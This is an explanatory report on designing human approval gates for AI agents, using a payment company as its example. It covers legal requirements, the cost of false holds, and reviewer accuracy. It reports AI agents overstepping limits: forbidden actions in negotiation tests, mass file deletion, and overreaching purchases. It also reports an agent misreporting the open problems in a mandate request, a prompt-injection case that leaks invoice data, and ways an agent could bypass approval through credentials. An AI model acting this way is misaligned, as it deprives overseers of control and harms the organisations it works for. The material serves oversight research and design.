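The FCA questioned whether boards are an effective control, but its figures don't show whether they are. Boards review the riskiest changes, so one would expect those changes to cause incidents more often even if the boards do some good. A high approval rate isn't proof of failure either, because if only about one major change in 25 would cause an incident, a perfect board would approve 96% of them. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend, though the prospect of a review may have led teams to fix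 or withdraw bad proposals. Emergency changes, which skip or shorten some of the usual steps, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time, but the FCA suggests that firms may have recorded some failed emergency changes under an incident that was already open.

The evidence also doesn't show that less control is better. Firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. The FCA describes peer review as prone to human error. Analyst firm Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but sending every change to a board had no correlation with it.

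Part of this applies to payments. A committee that meets every two weeks would know less about a supplier than the person who orders from it, and would spend time on $300 invoices that it needs for $300,000 ones. DORA's point about large batches doesn't apply, because ten late payments are still ten separate payments. Under the authority map, staff close to the work therefore make most decisions, and only the largest amounts need senior approval.

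### Who can overrule an AI system in practice

Researchers know much less about who can overrule an AI system at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, finds that most research on oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Neither kind can show whether employees get into trouble for disagreeing with the software.

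In a study closer to everyday work, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 employees, and then surveyed 115. Participants decided on an agent's requests according to the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were more willing to grant limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data or the power to delete things. Time pressure affected how closely they checked requests. Participants were mostly supervising agents that worked for them, so they had little to lose by refusing. A clerk who reviews recommendations from a system that senior managers chose is in a weaker position to refuse.

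From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the right to change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers who studied the system attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The low rate could also mean that the software was usually right, but the lack of time and fear of supervisors suggest that clerks had less authority in practice than on paper.

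Judges have secure positions and are used to giving reasons for their decisions, so they are freer to ignore a tool's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts Megan Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Their freedom to ignore the tool doesn't mean that they made better decisions than it would have.

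An organisation can check its own records for fictional authority. If a reviewer has never rejected a proposal, a manager should find out whether the reviewer could have, by asking what happened the last time someone in that job said no. The section on measuring reviewers covers the separate question of whether they notice errors.

### What the law requires

The law requires a person with real authority for some decisions. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that companies use to filter job applicants or decide on dismissals, and systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, but not systems for paying suppliers.

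*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring these systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that assigns reviews to an assistant who may not reject anything would therefore not meet this requirement, even if the assistant read every file carefully.

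These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the *National Law Review* reported that month. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery. Until then, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues, whether a human fallback has to be real will depend mostly on contracts. An employer buying recruitment software now could ask the seller to guarantee that the employer's staff can override and stop it.

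*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under draft European Commission guidelines, suppliers can't take a product out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer who can't overturn its output. The draft is open for consultation until 23 June 2026.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. European data-protection authorities have advised that a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. The article protects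 only individuals, so it would matter to the payment company mainly if it paid self-employed people.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on everyone below a certain score wouldn't make the decision a human one.

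The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover AI agents as well as older kinds of model. Financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply stronger controls, including human oversight, where the risk is greater. The guidelines wouldn't be legally binding, but the Authority considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when assessing that institution's risk. Banks would decide for themselves who has authority over what, whereas the EU's AI Act lists specific powers that a human overseer must have.

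### Enforcing the map in software

An authority map has no effect on an agent that can send payments without passing the approval gate. In ordinary office work, the person who approves a payment often also has the password that sends it. An agent, however, may have the password while the supervisor approves payments in a separate program, so the agent can pay whether or not the supervisor has agreed.

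In *Guarded Commits* (2026), Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues propose giving the password, or credential, to a small separate program called a commit adapter. The agent can act only by asking the adapter. The software records each reviewer's decision, with a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, in a ledger whose existing entries cannot be changed. The adapter carries out the action only if the ledger entry passes four checks.

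| Check | What must be true | A payment that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The steps that led to the action include the approval that this route requires | The agent sent it down an "urgent" route with no review |
| Policy and ledger | The decision was made under the rules and ledger entries fixed when the transaction began | The supervisor decided under last month's spending limits |
| Identity | The action is exactly the one that the reviewer approved | The account number changed after approval |
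| Reuse and automation | Any reused or automatic decision meets its own conditions | The agent reused an approval for an invoice with different bank details |

For the coverage check, the software, not the language model, records which steps ran, because an agent that skipped a review could also report that it took place. The identity check uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, so changing one digit of an account number changes the hash. If the reviewer corrects the payment, the ledger stores the hashes of the original, the correction and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

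The design depends on keeping the credential out of the agent's reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's credentials are accessible, so an agent there could bypass the adapter. They suggest that the software issue a short-lived credential that works for a single approved action, block the agent's network access to the payment service, or run the agent in a closed environment that contains no credentials. An attacker who took over the agent could then prevent payments but not forge an approval, although one who took over the adapter or the ledger could do both.

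The researchers haven't deployed the system, but they reconstructed the records it would have produced for 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The stored hashes matched in all 252,386 cases where the original item was available. They also generated 999 artificial workflows, some with a missing or wrong approval step, and their checker classified every one correctly. These results show that the records are feasible and that the checker works on the faults they chose, but not that the design would stop a real agent, that companies would keep credentials away from agents, or that the design would do better than existing tools. A record can also be valid even if the reviewer was wrong.

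The design allows one decision-maker per gate, so it can't yet enforce the payment company's rule that the finance manager and the finance director must jointly release payments over $50,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe how to extend it to several approvers but leave open how to ensure that those approvers are independent.

### How approvals go stale

An approval that was valid at 11:00 can be wrong by 14:00 because the amount has changed, the reviewer has lost the authority to decide, or the company has learned something new about the supplier. Guarded Commits handles a changed amount well because any change to the payment breaks the match with its hash.

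It is weaker on the others. The adapter checks each payment against the rules in force when its transaction began. If the finance director cuts the supervisor's limit at noon, payments already in progress would keep the old limit unless someone cancelled and restarted them. If the real supplier phones at 13:00 to say that the bank details given for it are false, the payment still matches its hash and could still go out. The company should therefore make approvals expire quickly, check the supplier's record again just before payment, and let anyone hold a payment between approval and release.

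Reusing old approvals is riskier still. Guarded Commits allows it only if the rules are unchanged, the new case matches the old one on a fixed list of details, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. On the past decisions, this would have avoided from 0.9% of reviews (for code changes) to 72% (for writing suggestions). But about 38% of the reused decisions on writing suggestions differed from what the person had actually decided. Whether someone accepts a suggested sentence depends on more than the text before it, and the matching used little else.

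A rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review did worse, since people had edited about 63% of the translations it would have published unchanged. Some of those edits may have been matters of taste, and the researchers treat disagreement as a sign of trouble, not a count of errors. They conclude that a record of past agreement shouldn't be enough to authorise automation, and that whoever writes the rule must state which cases it covers and which faults its checks can't detect. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because a tired reviewer also approves repeatedly.

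### Letting software decide within limits

Guarded Commits checks that someone has made a decision. Two other designs let software make more of the decisions itself. In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), Shi, Mo and colleagues describe software that approves, revises or blocks an agent's proposal, or escalates it to a higher authority. The software compares each proposal with the agent's role, the company's policies and private limits such as the lowest price a seller will accept.

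They tested the layer on 50 simulated negotiations in which a selling agent faced difficult buyers. Some buyers invented personal crises to get a lower price, and others tried to extract bank details. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the agent took at least one forbidden action in 88% of negotiations without the layer and in none with it. The fall to zero partly follows from the test's design, because the layer enforced much the same limits that defined a violation. The share of negotiations ending in an acceptable deal rose from 12% to 96% with the layer. A separate, more informative comparison found that telling the agent the rules in its instructions didn't help. Violations occurred in 98% of those negotiations, compared with 94% when the agent had no controls. Versions that could only block proposals reached an acceptable deal in about 60% of negotiations, compared with 94% for the full system,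 which could also repair them.

No person took part in those repairs. In the test, "escalation" meant that software replaced a forbidden price with the nearest permitted one, so an offer of $85 became $90 if that was the seller's minimum. This works for haggling, where many prices are acceptable. At the payment company, the same method would reduce the payment on a $5,400 invoice to $5,000, which the supervisor could release. That would underpay the supplier and keep the finance manager out of the decision. The authority map should therefore also show who may revise an action, and a revised payment should go back to whoever approved the original.

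Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, argues that agents could take over much of the human work of reviewing company projects. The proposal includes a standing mandate, which gives an agent advance permission to accept certain problems on stated conditions. In one test, an agent found that a project's operating manual was still a draft. It approved the project on condition that someone finish the manual before launch, and the problem stayed open in the record. Separate software checked that the agent had an active mandate for that stage, had listed the open problems, and was allowed to accept each one.

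Across 300 invented projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash asked to use its mandate 864 times, and the software refused 466 of the requests, or 54%. It refused 40 of 394 requests from GPT-5.6 Luna and 14 of 216 from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. In one project, Gemini made a request that left out an open problem and another that included a problem no one could waive. Gemini was also the most accurate of the three models, so judging projects well didn't mean it understood its own authority equally well. The refusals worked as intended, but they covered only what the software could check. For instance, it required each approval to contain a condition but didn't judge whether the condition was useful.

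People may also write poor mandates. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of the agent's overreaching actions than either approving each action or having a model review them. Because the day was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well a finance department's own mandates would work.

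The payment company could still use a narrow mandate, such as letting the agent release up to 20 held payments a day, each of no more than $100, to suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for a year. A clerk could release any one of these payments, but over 250 working days the mandate could cover $500,000. Signing it is therefore a $500,000 decision, and under the company's map the finance manager and the finance director must approve it together.

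## Counting what false holds cost

Only about one in seven of the payments that the company's screen holds is wrong, even though the screen flags 80% of wrong payments and only 5% of correct ones. The reason is that there are 99 correct payments for every wrong one, so the smaller percentage produces far more holds. The share of holds that are justified is:

8 / (8 + 49.5) = 14%

More generally, if *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong actions that the screen flags, and *f* the share of correct actions that it flags, the justified share is *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*). The table shows how this share changes when one number changes.

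| Change to the example | Wrong payments held per day | Correct payments held per day | Holds that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| The screen flags every wrong payment | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| The screen flags 1% of correct payments, not 5% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| The agent makes 100 errors a day, not 10 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| The agent makes 1 error a day, not 10 | 0.8 | about 50 | 2% |

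Finding the last two wrong payments barely changes the share of holds that are justified, but flagging fewer correct payments more than triples it. In the last row, the company buys a better agent and keeps the same screen. Its reviewers do almost as much work as before, though only about one hold in 63 is justified, so the company needs to adjust the screen whenever the agent improves.

A low share doesn't show that the holds are a waste. That depends on what a false hold costs compared with a missed error.

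### The price of one hold

In the example, a false hold costs the company $20. The reviewer spends six minutes comparing the invoice with the order and contacting the supplier if necessary, which costs $6 at $60 an hour. The delay costs another $14 on average. That might consist of $10 in lost discounts, if one held payment in four misses a 2% early-payment discount on a $2,000 invoice, and $4 for the four minutes someone spends answering the supplier's questions about each hold.

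At $20 each, 49.5 false holds cost $990 a day, or about $250,000 over 250 working days. The gate can stop eight wrong payments a day, each of which would cost $900 after an attempted rollback, so it saves up to $7,200 a day. The gate is clearly worth having, since false holds cost only about $124 for each wrong payment it stops. But that figure is an average, and the gate may still include a rule that has held hundreds of payments and never caught an error. Whether to hold a particular payment depends on its own risk, which the section on thresholds covers.

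The $14 also covers only what the delay costs the company. Most suppliers lose little by waiting a day. Borrowing $2,000 for a day at 12% a year costs 66 cents. A small supplier that needs the money to pay wages that afternoon could lose much more.

### How a six-minute review becomes a longer wait

A held payment also has to wait for the reviewer to finish with the ones ahead of it. The authority map divides held payments among several people, but the calculation is simpler if one person with a seven-hour day reviews them all. The 57.5 holds take 345 of that person's 420 minutes, so the reviewer is busy 82% of the time. The standard formula for a queue with one server then gives the average time a payment spends in review, including the review itself:

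6 / (1 − 345/420) = about 34 minutes

The formula gives a long-run average. It assumes that holds arrive at random throughout the day, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average would be about 20 minutes. If the agent prepared all its payments overnight and the whole day's holds were waiting at 9 a.m., the average would be almost three hours.

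| Correct payments flagged | Holds per day | Reviewer's time used | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38 | 54% | 13 minutes |
| 5% | 57.5 | 82% | 34 minutes |
| 6% | 67 | 96% | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 10% | 107 | More than 100% | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 37 a day |

One reviewer can handle 70 payments a day. As daily holds approach 70, a small increase causes a long delay because the reviewer has hardly any spare time to catch up after a busy hour. At 10%, the reviewer never catches up. After a five-day week, 185 payments are waiting, and a new one waits more than two and a half days.

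A hold therefore doesn't always cost $20. When the reviewer is 82% busy, one more hold a day adds a little over three hours of waiting in total. Only about half an hour of that is the extra payment's own wait, and the rest falls on the payments behind it. Someone writing a new rule for the screen will probably think only about the payments it catches and miss most of the delay it causes.

A second reviewer would cost $420 a day and could keep up even if the screen flagged 10% of correct payments. The company could also review large or urgent payments first, but then the small ones would wait longer.

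### Costs outside the organisation

The payment company can at least see what it pays its reviewers. When software declines a genuine card payment, often nobody reviews the decision. The shop loses a sale, the customer may have no other way to pay, and the bank that declined the card loses little more than its fee. A bank that has to refund customers for fraud therefore has a much stronger reason to decline doubtful payments than to avoid declining good ones.

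The bank bears more of the cost of alerts about possible money laundering, because it has to pay investigators to review them. Money laundering is also rare. If one transfer in 1,000 were criminal and the bank's software were as accurate as the payment company's screen, about 98% of its alerts would be false, as in the last row of the first table. A bank that freezes a whole account during an investigation also shifts much of the burden to the customer, because the freeze blocks rent and electricity payments along with the suspicious transfer.

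Regulators have found these costs easier to list than to measure. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, considered longer holds on customers' accounts in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026). FINRA expects some customers to miss investments or other time-sensitive transactions. It expects others to resent the intrusion and move their money elsewhere, which would inconvenience them and lose the broker their business. FINRA thinks these costs would probably grow with the length of the hold but says it is "unable to gauge their magnitude".

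The UK had a similar difficulty when it gave banks more time to investigate suspicious payments. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's assessments of new regulations, objected to the Treasury's first version. According to the RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the Treasury then dealt satisfactorily with several issues, including costs to business that it had not expressed in money. Costs without a monetary figure are easy to leave out of a comparison with fraud losses, which come in exact amounts. An organisation that can't put a figure on its suppliers' delays should therefore at least report how many correct payments it held, and for how long, alongside the fraud it prevented.

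### Oversight as a share of an agent's running costs

*Where AI agents pay off* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives one of the few published figures for what reviewing an agent costs. Human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable costs of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking, and the language model's tokens often account for only 20–25%. When a bank uses an agent to take on new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10–20% of its runs, compared with the just under 6% of payments that the payment company reviews.

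The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud services and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't explain how it calculated them or how many banks they cover, so they are better used as a rough guide than a benchmark. They also count all oversight, so they don't show how much of the review was unnecessary.

Even so, they suggest that a bank would save more by reducing reviews than by reducing token costs. If oversight is 70–75% of the variable cost, halving the number of reviews would save more than a third of that cost, while free tokens would save at most a quarter. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler. Code-writing agents, however, use so many tokens that the model itself can be a significant expense.

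A high oversight share isn't evidence of too much oversight, though. If tokens became cheaper and the reviewers' work stayed the same, the share would rise. The total cost can also be low when the share is high. In McKinsey's illustration of a bank opening an account, which involves two to four teams of human overseers, the cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. A bank could cut the share to zero by removing every reviewer, but an expensive mistake could then wipe out the savings.

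### When people switch the gate off

False holds have an indirect cost that can exceed all the others. People who answer too many unnecessary requests may turn the gate off or approve everything. At the payment company, switching off the gate for a day would avoid $990 in false holds but allow up to $7,200 in losses, which is more than false holds cost in a week. Reviewers who leave the gate on may also become less attentive, which the next section covers.

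The best evidence that people switch gates off comes from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. About 70% came from GitHub issue pages, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws.

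In 80 of the 290 reports, automatic approval was among the causes. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, a request didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In total, problems with user review were among the causes in 105 reports.

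People also switched off narrower protections. One Cursor user disabled a safeguard against deletion so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some products run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files they can reach. When the sandbox blocks legitimate work, the software offers to run the command outside it, and repeated offers lead some users to disable the sandbox altogether.

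Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused damage. The 80 reports therefore can't be counted as 80 disasters that a reviewer would have prevented. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label the full set, then checked its work. They had no count of sessions in which people used automatic approval and nothing went wrong, so the study can't show how much the setting raises the risk. The reports also can't establish that each user chose the setting because of fatigue, although hundreds of requests in a session make that plausible.

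Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to ask users for approval less often and at a better time. This file system keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete without asking because the original files remain untouched. At the end, the user sees one list of changes and keeps or discards them. YoloFS interrupts only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a file containing a password, because reading a secret can't be undone. The user can answer once for a file, and the answer applies to every command that tries to open it.

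In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed less input from users and succeeded 99% of the time, as often as agents without it. In another 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, they mistook the damage for part of the task, but the changes were still held for the user, who could reject them. The researchers were testing their own system, and the tests don't show whether a tired user would spot the problem in the final list of changes.

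The payment company could copy part of this. If its bank sends payments once a day, the agent can prepare them all beforehand without interrupting anyone, and a reviewer can then check the flagged ones together. This delays no supplier as long as the review finishes before the bank's deadline. The company would need enough reviewers at that hour, since all the holds would arrive at once. It could also stop holding invoices over a supplier's new bank account once a reviewer has confirmed that account by phone.

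### Time limits, notice and a route to challenge

If nobody is required to end a hold, it can cost far more than $20. Regulators have addressed this problem for banks and brokers that stop customers' payments on suspicion of fraud, and their rules offer two models.

The American model is FINRA's Rule 2165, which protects brokers from liability under certain other FINRA rules when they hold a withdrawal or trade because they reasonably believe someone is financially exploiting the customer. The customer must be at least 65, or an adult who the broker reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The British model is a set of regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024, with guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The table draws on the rule's text in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) and on the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based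 approach to payments* (2024).

| | FINRA Rule 2165 | UK payment delays |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a hold | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer |
| First time limit | 15 business days | No longer than the enquiries need, and at most four business days |
| Extensions | 10 days if an internal review supports the belief, then 30 if the broker has also reported the case to an authority or court | None under these regulations |
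| Notice | Within two business days, with the reason | As soon as possible, with the reason and what the bank needs from the customer |
| Compensation for delay | None in the rule | Interest and charges that the delay directly causes |

FINRA Rule 2165 makes each extension of a hold harder to get than the last. A broker can begin a hold on its own belief, but it must start an internal review immediately, and the hold can continue past 25 business days only if the broker has involved an outside authority. Only people in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may authorise a hold, and the broker must record the name and title of whoever does. This is much stricter than the previous section's recommendation to let almost any employee hold a payment, but a hold under Rule 2165 can keep someone from their savings for 55 business days, and the case for restricting who may start a hold gets stronger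 the longer it can last.

The British rules are stricter about suspicion. The FCA warns that a payment can be unusual without being suspicious, and that being unusual only justifies a first enquiry. Screening software can easily flag a merely unusual payment as suspicious, because it often detects fraud by looking for payments that differ from earlier ones. A supplier's first invoice from a new country is unusual, but the company should look for another sign of a problem before it keeps the supplier waiting for days. The bank must also pay once it has established that it should. Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* explains that the bank can't adopt a policy of waiting until the end of the fourth day.

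Making the bank pay for some of the delay gives it a reason to hurry. For instance, if a delay makes a customer late with a credit card payment, the bank owes the resulting interest and charges. But it doesn't owe anything for an investment the customer missed. Delays can also hurt shops. Some firms that responded to the FCA's consultation worried that a shop would assume a delayed payment had been cancelled and keep the goods, even though the money might arrive days later.

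The time limit is hard to set because an investigation can outlast it. In a 2020 FINRA survey of brokers, about 53% said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, the maximum at the time. FINRA raised the maximum to 55 business days in 2022 and now wants to allow 145, or about 29 weeks, because brokers report that the authorities often haven't finished within 55. The American Securities Association, a trade body, has warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts (InvestmentNews, *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, 2026).

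FINRA also wants a shorter "speed bump" for customers of any age. In January 2026 it suggested five business days. The broker Fidelity asked for 20, and wanted to choose whether to notify most customers. The version FINRA (2026) filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August allows ten. These disagreements are partly about the purpose of the hold. A few days may be enough to phone a customer and explain how a common fraud works, but an official investigation can take more than a year.

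The payment company's main check is a phone call to the supplier, so it can set a short limit on holds of two working days. Under its authority map, an unanswered hold on a small payment reaches the finance director after ten working hours, which leaves the director four hours of the second day to decide. Payments over $50,000 need the same limit because under the map they could otherwise wait indefinitely.

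The company should tell the supplier about a hold on the day it starts. A useful notice includes the invoice number, the reason for the hold, the evidence that would settle the question and the name of someone other than the original reviewer who can hear a complaint. The notice can save time, since the supplier may send the missing delivery note at once. It could also warn a fraudster. Both sets of rules make exceptions for people suspected of involvement, and the company can avoid most of the problem by using contact details it held before the suspicious invoice arrived.

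A hold should also cover as little as possible. FINRA's guidance lets a broker restrict a whole account only if the broker can still let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. Likewise, the payment company should hold the invoice with new bank details but keep paying the supplier's other invoices to its old, confirmed account.

Someone also needs to check how people use these rules. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA consults on enabling a risk-based approach to payment processing* (2024), the FCA planned to monitor payment delays and identify firms whose practice differed from the rest. The payment company can check its own screening rules and reviewers in the same way. If one rule causes a third of all holds and has caught nothing in six months, someone should have to justify keeping it.

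### What happens when the time runs out

When a hold expires without a decision, the gate must either release or refuse the action. Both legal models favour release. A broker whose hold has expired loses the protection of Rule 2165. In Britain, the FCA says that delaying a payment doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse it, so a bank that is still suspicious after four days but has no further evidence gains no new right to refuse.

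This is reasonable because the money belongs to the customer, and the institution should have to justify keeping it. The payment company is holding its own money, although it may owe that money to a supplier. Releasing by default would also help fraudsters, who could submit many odd-looking invoices and wait for the time limit to pass. But if the company refuses by default, it can leave the queue understaffed while its suppliers bear most of the cost.

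If the screen flags 10% of correct payments, it holds 107 payments a day, but one reviewer can check only 70, so the other 37 expire. If the reviewer picks which payments to check without regard to risk, about three of those 37 are wrong and 34 are correct.

| Policy | What happens each day | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release expired holds | About three wrong payments go out | About $2,500, at $900 each |
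| Refuse expired holds | About 34 correct invoices go unpaid until someone resubmits them | $420 if each refusal costs about $12, and more if it costs more |
| Hire a second reviewer | Reviewers check every held payment | $420 |

Refusal is cheaper than release if refusing a correct payment costs less than about $73. It is cheaper than a second reviewer only if each refusal costs less than about $12, which is unlikely when someone has to re-enter the payment and apologise to the supplier. The company should therefore refuse expired payments, but treat each expired hold as a failure of the gate. If expiry becomes common, it should add reviewers or hold fewer payments. A refusal should cancel only the proposed payment and leave the supplier's invoice open, with a named employee responsible for resolving it.

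For decisions about people, the better default when nobody reviews a case in time depends on what the AI system has proposed. If it proposes to suspend a benefit, the office should refuse, so that the claimant keeps receiving money. If it proposes to make a claimant's first payment, refusing could leave the person without food, so the office should usually release the payment and check it afterwards. The office could recover an overpayment, though it would have to do so without pushing the claimant into hardship. An email that would send personal data outside the organisation should never go out just because a time limit has passed, since the organisation can't make the recipient forget the data.

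## Measuring whether reviewers catch the errors put before them

The saving of $7,200 a day in the previous section is correct only if reviewers stop all eight wrong payments that the screen holds. If a reviewer studies a fraudulent invoice for six minutes and then approves it, the hold only delays the loss. A gate's value therefore depends on its reviewers' detection rate, the share of wrong actions sent to them that they stop.

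A reviewer who refused every payment would have a detection rate of 100%, so the company also needs to know the rate of wrongful refusal, the share of correct actions put before reviewers that they refuse. Overall accuracy can't replace these two figures, because a reviewer who approved all 57.5 daily holds without opening them would be right 86% of the time but catch no errors.

The company can estimate both rates from its records. Suppose over 20 working days reviewers stopped 120 wrong payments and approved 40 others that later turned out to be wrong. Their detection rate is 120/160, or 75%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For a reviewer who saw only 40 of those cases, the margin is about 13 points, which is too wide for ranking staff. The estimate is probably too high, because some approved errors are never discovered. Planting test cases with known answers avoids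 this problem, as the section on testing explains.

### What the approval screen shows

Some wrong actions look harmless on their own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

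The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Wrong actions stopped | Correct actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
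| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the log screen, organised around a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe actions with the plain prompt and 24.2% with the summary, while their approval of benign actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. They became slightly stricter overall, but mostly they became better at telling benign and unsafe actions apart.

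Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form, and the summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

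If the payment company's reviewers behaved like these volunteers, replacing the plain prompt with the summary would stop about 2.5 more wrong payments a day and refuse about three more correct ones. If each missed error costs $900, the change would be worthwhile unless each wrongful refusal costs more than about $770. But the volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis. Half the proposals were also malicious, compared with one in seven of the company's holds, and people who rarely see a bad request may look less closely.

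The experiment also assumed that the summary was correct. In a separate test, the software that would supply these summaries identified 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusted it could overlook the other 13, so Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. They also let the software block actions by itself. With one agent, this cut the malicious runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. A company can therefore let software block the violations it can recognise and have reviewers handle the cases where evidence is missing.

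For the $2,000 invoice, a useful screen would show that the payment goes to an account the company has never paid and that the account number came from an email received last week. It would link to the email and to the supplier's old record.

### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to help reviewers is to have people make some decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, using the simulated day described in the section on authority. Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned outcomes and analyses before collecting the main data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what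 the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Requests per participant | Time spent, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant sets a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

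After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The gap between rule writers and the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the agent completed most of the required actions.

The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 went ahead under "allow" rules. It is unclear why participants approved so readily. "Never" rules had already removed some requests that strict participants would have refused, which would raise the approval rate for the rest, but this can't explain why the group blocked less overall.

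The model-assisted group is the closest to an approval gate. Its participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A better screen couldn't have prevented any of those approvals, because the model had already referred all seven actions to every participant.

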